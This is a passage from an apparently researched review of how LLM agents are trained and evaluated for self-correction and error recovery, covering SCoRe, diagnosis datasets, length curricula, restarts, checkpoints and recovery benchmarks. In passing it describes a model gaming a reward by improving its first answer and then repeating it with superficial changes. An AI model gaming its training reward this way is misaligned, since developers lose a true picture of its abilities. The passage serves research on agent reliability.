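| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The untrained model changed more than three right answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer it fixed. Training on successful corrections made this worse, because every example showed an answer that needed changing. Adding examples of right answers that should stay the same made the model stop correcting anything.

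As supervised training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from its original version but worse at correcting its current answers.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first stage rewards the model's second answer while keeping its first answer close to what the original model would have written. Without this constraint, the model could earn the reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it with superficial changes. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first.

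After this training, the second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points instead of lowering it by 11.2. Most of the change came from the model spoiling fewer right answers. The share of problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The trained model also got more first answers right, so it had fewer to correct.

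Later methods prevent these problems in other ways. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, and finds that rewarding only the final attempt works best. Its training begins by generating many second attempts from the same first attempt. Differences in reward can then come only from the corrections, which may be why it needs no bonus. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to critique its first answer, revise it if the critique finds an error, and otherwise stop. This protects correct answers only if the critique is accurate.

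### Learning to diagnose errors

Some datasets teach diagnosis separately from repair. *AgentDebug* provides annotated failures from ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop, and a larger training set of diagnoses that some models proposed and others reviewed. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on this larger set detected errors better than GPT-4.1. Feedback from the debugging system raised agents' success rate by 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 40% to about 50%. But the debugger is a separate model, so the agent itself hasn't learned to repair its mistakes.

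In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), reinforcement learning on labelled steps raised a model's accuracy at judging new steps from 55.3% to 74.6%. Better judgement would help most with errors that an agent can fix once it knows about them. When Hu and colleagues warned agents that they had made an error, 13 of the 15 additional recoveries were from misreading a detail on the screen. To recover from planning errors, agents usually also needed a hint about where the error was. Even with that hint, they recovered in only 2 of 86 cases where the error was about when to end the task.

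General reasoning doesn't guarantee better recovery either. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tested agents on phone tasks just after they had made an error. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini Flash 3.0 did worse, while GUI-Owl-1.5-32B and GPT-5.6 Terra did much better. *AndroidFlux* attributes the difference to reinforcement learning on graphical interfaces, which only the two that improved had received. A comparison of four models that differ in many other ways can't establish this cause, but a model can clearly produce text that looks like checking without getting better at recovery.

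### Longer tasks and shorter contexts

Repairing mistakes on short tasks may not prepare an agent for errors that surface hours later, but an agent that hardly ever succeeds on long tasks learns little from them. A *length curriculum*, such as the one *h1* proposes, therefore lengthens the tasks gradually. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and succeeds on half of one-hour tasks. Given eight attempts at each task, it succeeds at least once on about 90% of two-hour tasks, 40% of four-hour tasks and 3% of eight-hour tasks. Two-hour tasks therefore give it plenty of successes to learn from, and once it does well on them, four-hour tasks will too.

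The later parts of a lengthened training task should depend on the earlier ones. A string of unrelated problems gives an agent practice with long contexts, but not with discovering in the third hour that a decision it made in the first hour was wrong.

Developers can also train an agent to manage its context, as with MEM1's summaries. MEM1 retains only what it puts in its summaries, so rewarding correct final answers also trains it to keep the information it needs. In an error analysis of terminal agents, *Meta-Task* (2026) attributes 47.3% of failures to summaries that dropped essential task constraints. A harness could prevent some of these failures by always keeping the original instructions in full.

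A summary can also include a false belief but leave out the evidence against it. An agent trained only on runs where its summaries were accurate gets no practice at doubting them.

### What can developers do without training?

A harness can restart a failing run, return it to a verified checkpoint or split the task into parts. Suppose an agent gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.99, so it completes 37% of runs without a mistake. With a perfect test at the end and one full restart if it fails, the agent succeeds 60% of the time and repeats 63% of its work on average. With a perfect test after every ten steps and one retry of each failed segment, it succeeds 91% of the time and repeats only about 10% of its work. If the tests miss a fifth of the failed segments, success drops to 76%.

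This calculation assumes that failures are random. Repeated runs of the same task often end the same way, so retries will help less than calculated.

Restarting also requires a way to tell which runs are failing. Lee proposes judging this by how closely a run keeps to the usual tools. On tasks that a model passes only some of the time, restarting the worst third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise success among the restarted runs by an estimated 8.8 percentage points, or about 3 points across all runs. But the method requires earlier successes on the same task, and a supervisor can't easily know when a run is three quarters finished.

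*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes more general, lightweight monitors that are trained only on healthy runs and catch 71% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. If 100 of 1,000 runs were going to fail, such a monitor would stop 71 of those, along with 45 of the 900 healthy runs.

Checkpoints require reliable tests partway through the task and an environment that the harness can restore. The checkpoint must also predate the fault, and the agent must act differently after it is restored. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. They also warn that an agent restored by current frameworks can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments.

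Splitting a task keeps each context short, but it helps only if the state handed to the next part is correct. When Zhao restarted Qwen3-8B halfway through a calculation, the model received the correct starting value. Had that value been wrong, even flawless arithmetic would usually have produced a wrong answer. Handovers can also introduce errors. In 10 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original fault was in the messages or records that assigned the work at the start.

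### How should progress be measured?

An agent's 50% time horizon can lengthen because it repairs more of its mistakes or because it makes fewer, so a longer horizon can't show whether the agent has learned to repair them. To measure repair, researchers can start different agents from the same known errors. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) does this with mistakes that agents made naturally in customer-service, tool-use and app tasks. The best model recovered in 16% of cases unaided and in 27% with guidance on how to do so.

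The result of such a test depends on whether it counts repaired errors or completed tasks. With guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors in the customer-service tasks but completed none of those tasks. In the app tasks, 40 of 84 successful continuations left the original error in place. Dokme and colleagues therefore score both, and also check whether the repair lasts and whether the agent damages anything else.

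The choice of errors matters just as much. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without help. Those errors came from ordinary runs and included easy slips, so the figure isn't comparable with the 16%. A fair test of training would use the same errors before and after training, including kinds that weren't in the training data. It would also include starting points with no error, to detect agents that have learned to make unnecessary changes to correct work.

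*AndroidFlux* measures an agent's success rate from just before an error and from just after it, which helps separate recovery from general ability. If training raises the pre-error rate from 60% to 80% and the post-error rate from 30% to 40%, the agent is better at the task, but an error still halves its success rate. If the pre-error rate stays at 60% and the post-error rate rises from 30% to 45%, the agent has become better at recovering.

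Bu and colleagues tested whether agents can still fix old mistakes by starting them at several fixed distances from the error. Their 32-billion-parameter model succeeded 41.8% of the time when started one step after the error and 33.2% when started five steps after. OpenCUA-32B, another computer-use model, fell from 37.2% to 25.9%, a somewhat steeper relative decline.

None of these tests measures how the hazard changes during an ordinary run. To measure that, researchers would need to apply Zhao's checkpoint design, with the same task at two lengths, before and after training. Suppose one method lowers the hazard equally throughout a task and another lowers it only after the first hour. Both could produce the same 50% horizon, but only the first would show an improvement at a one-hour checkpoint.
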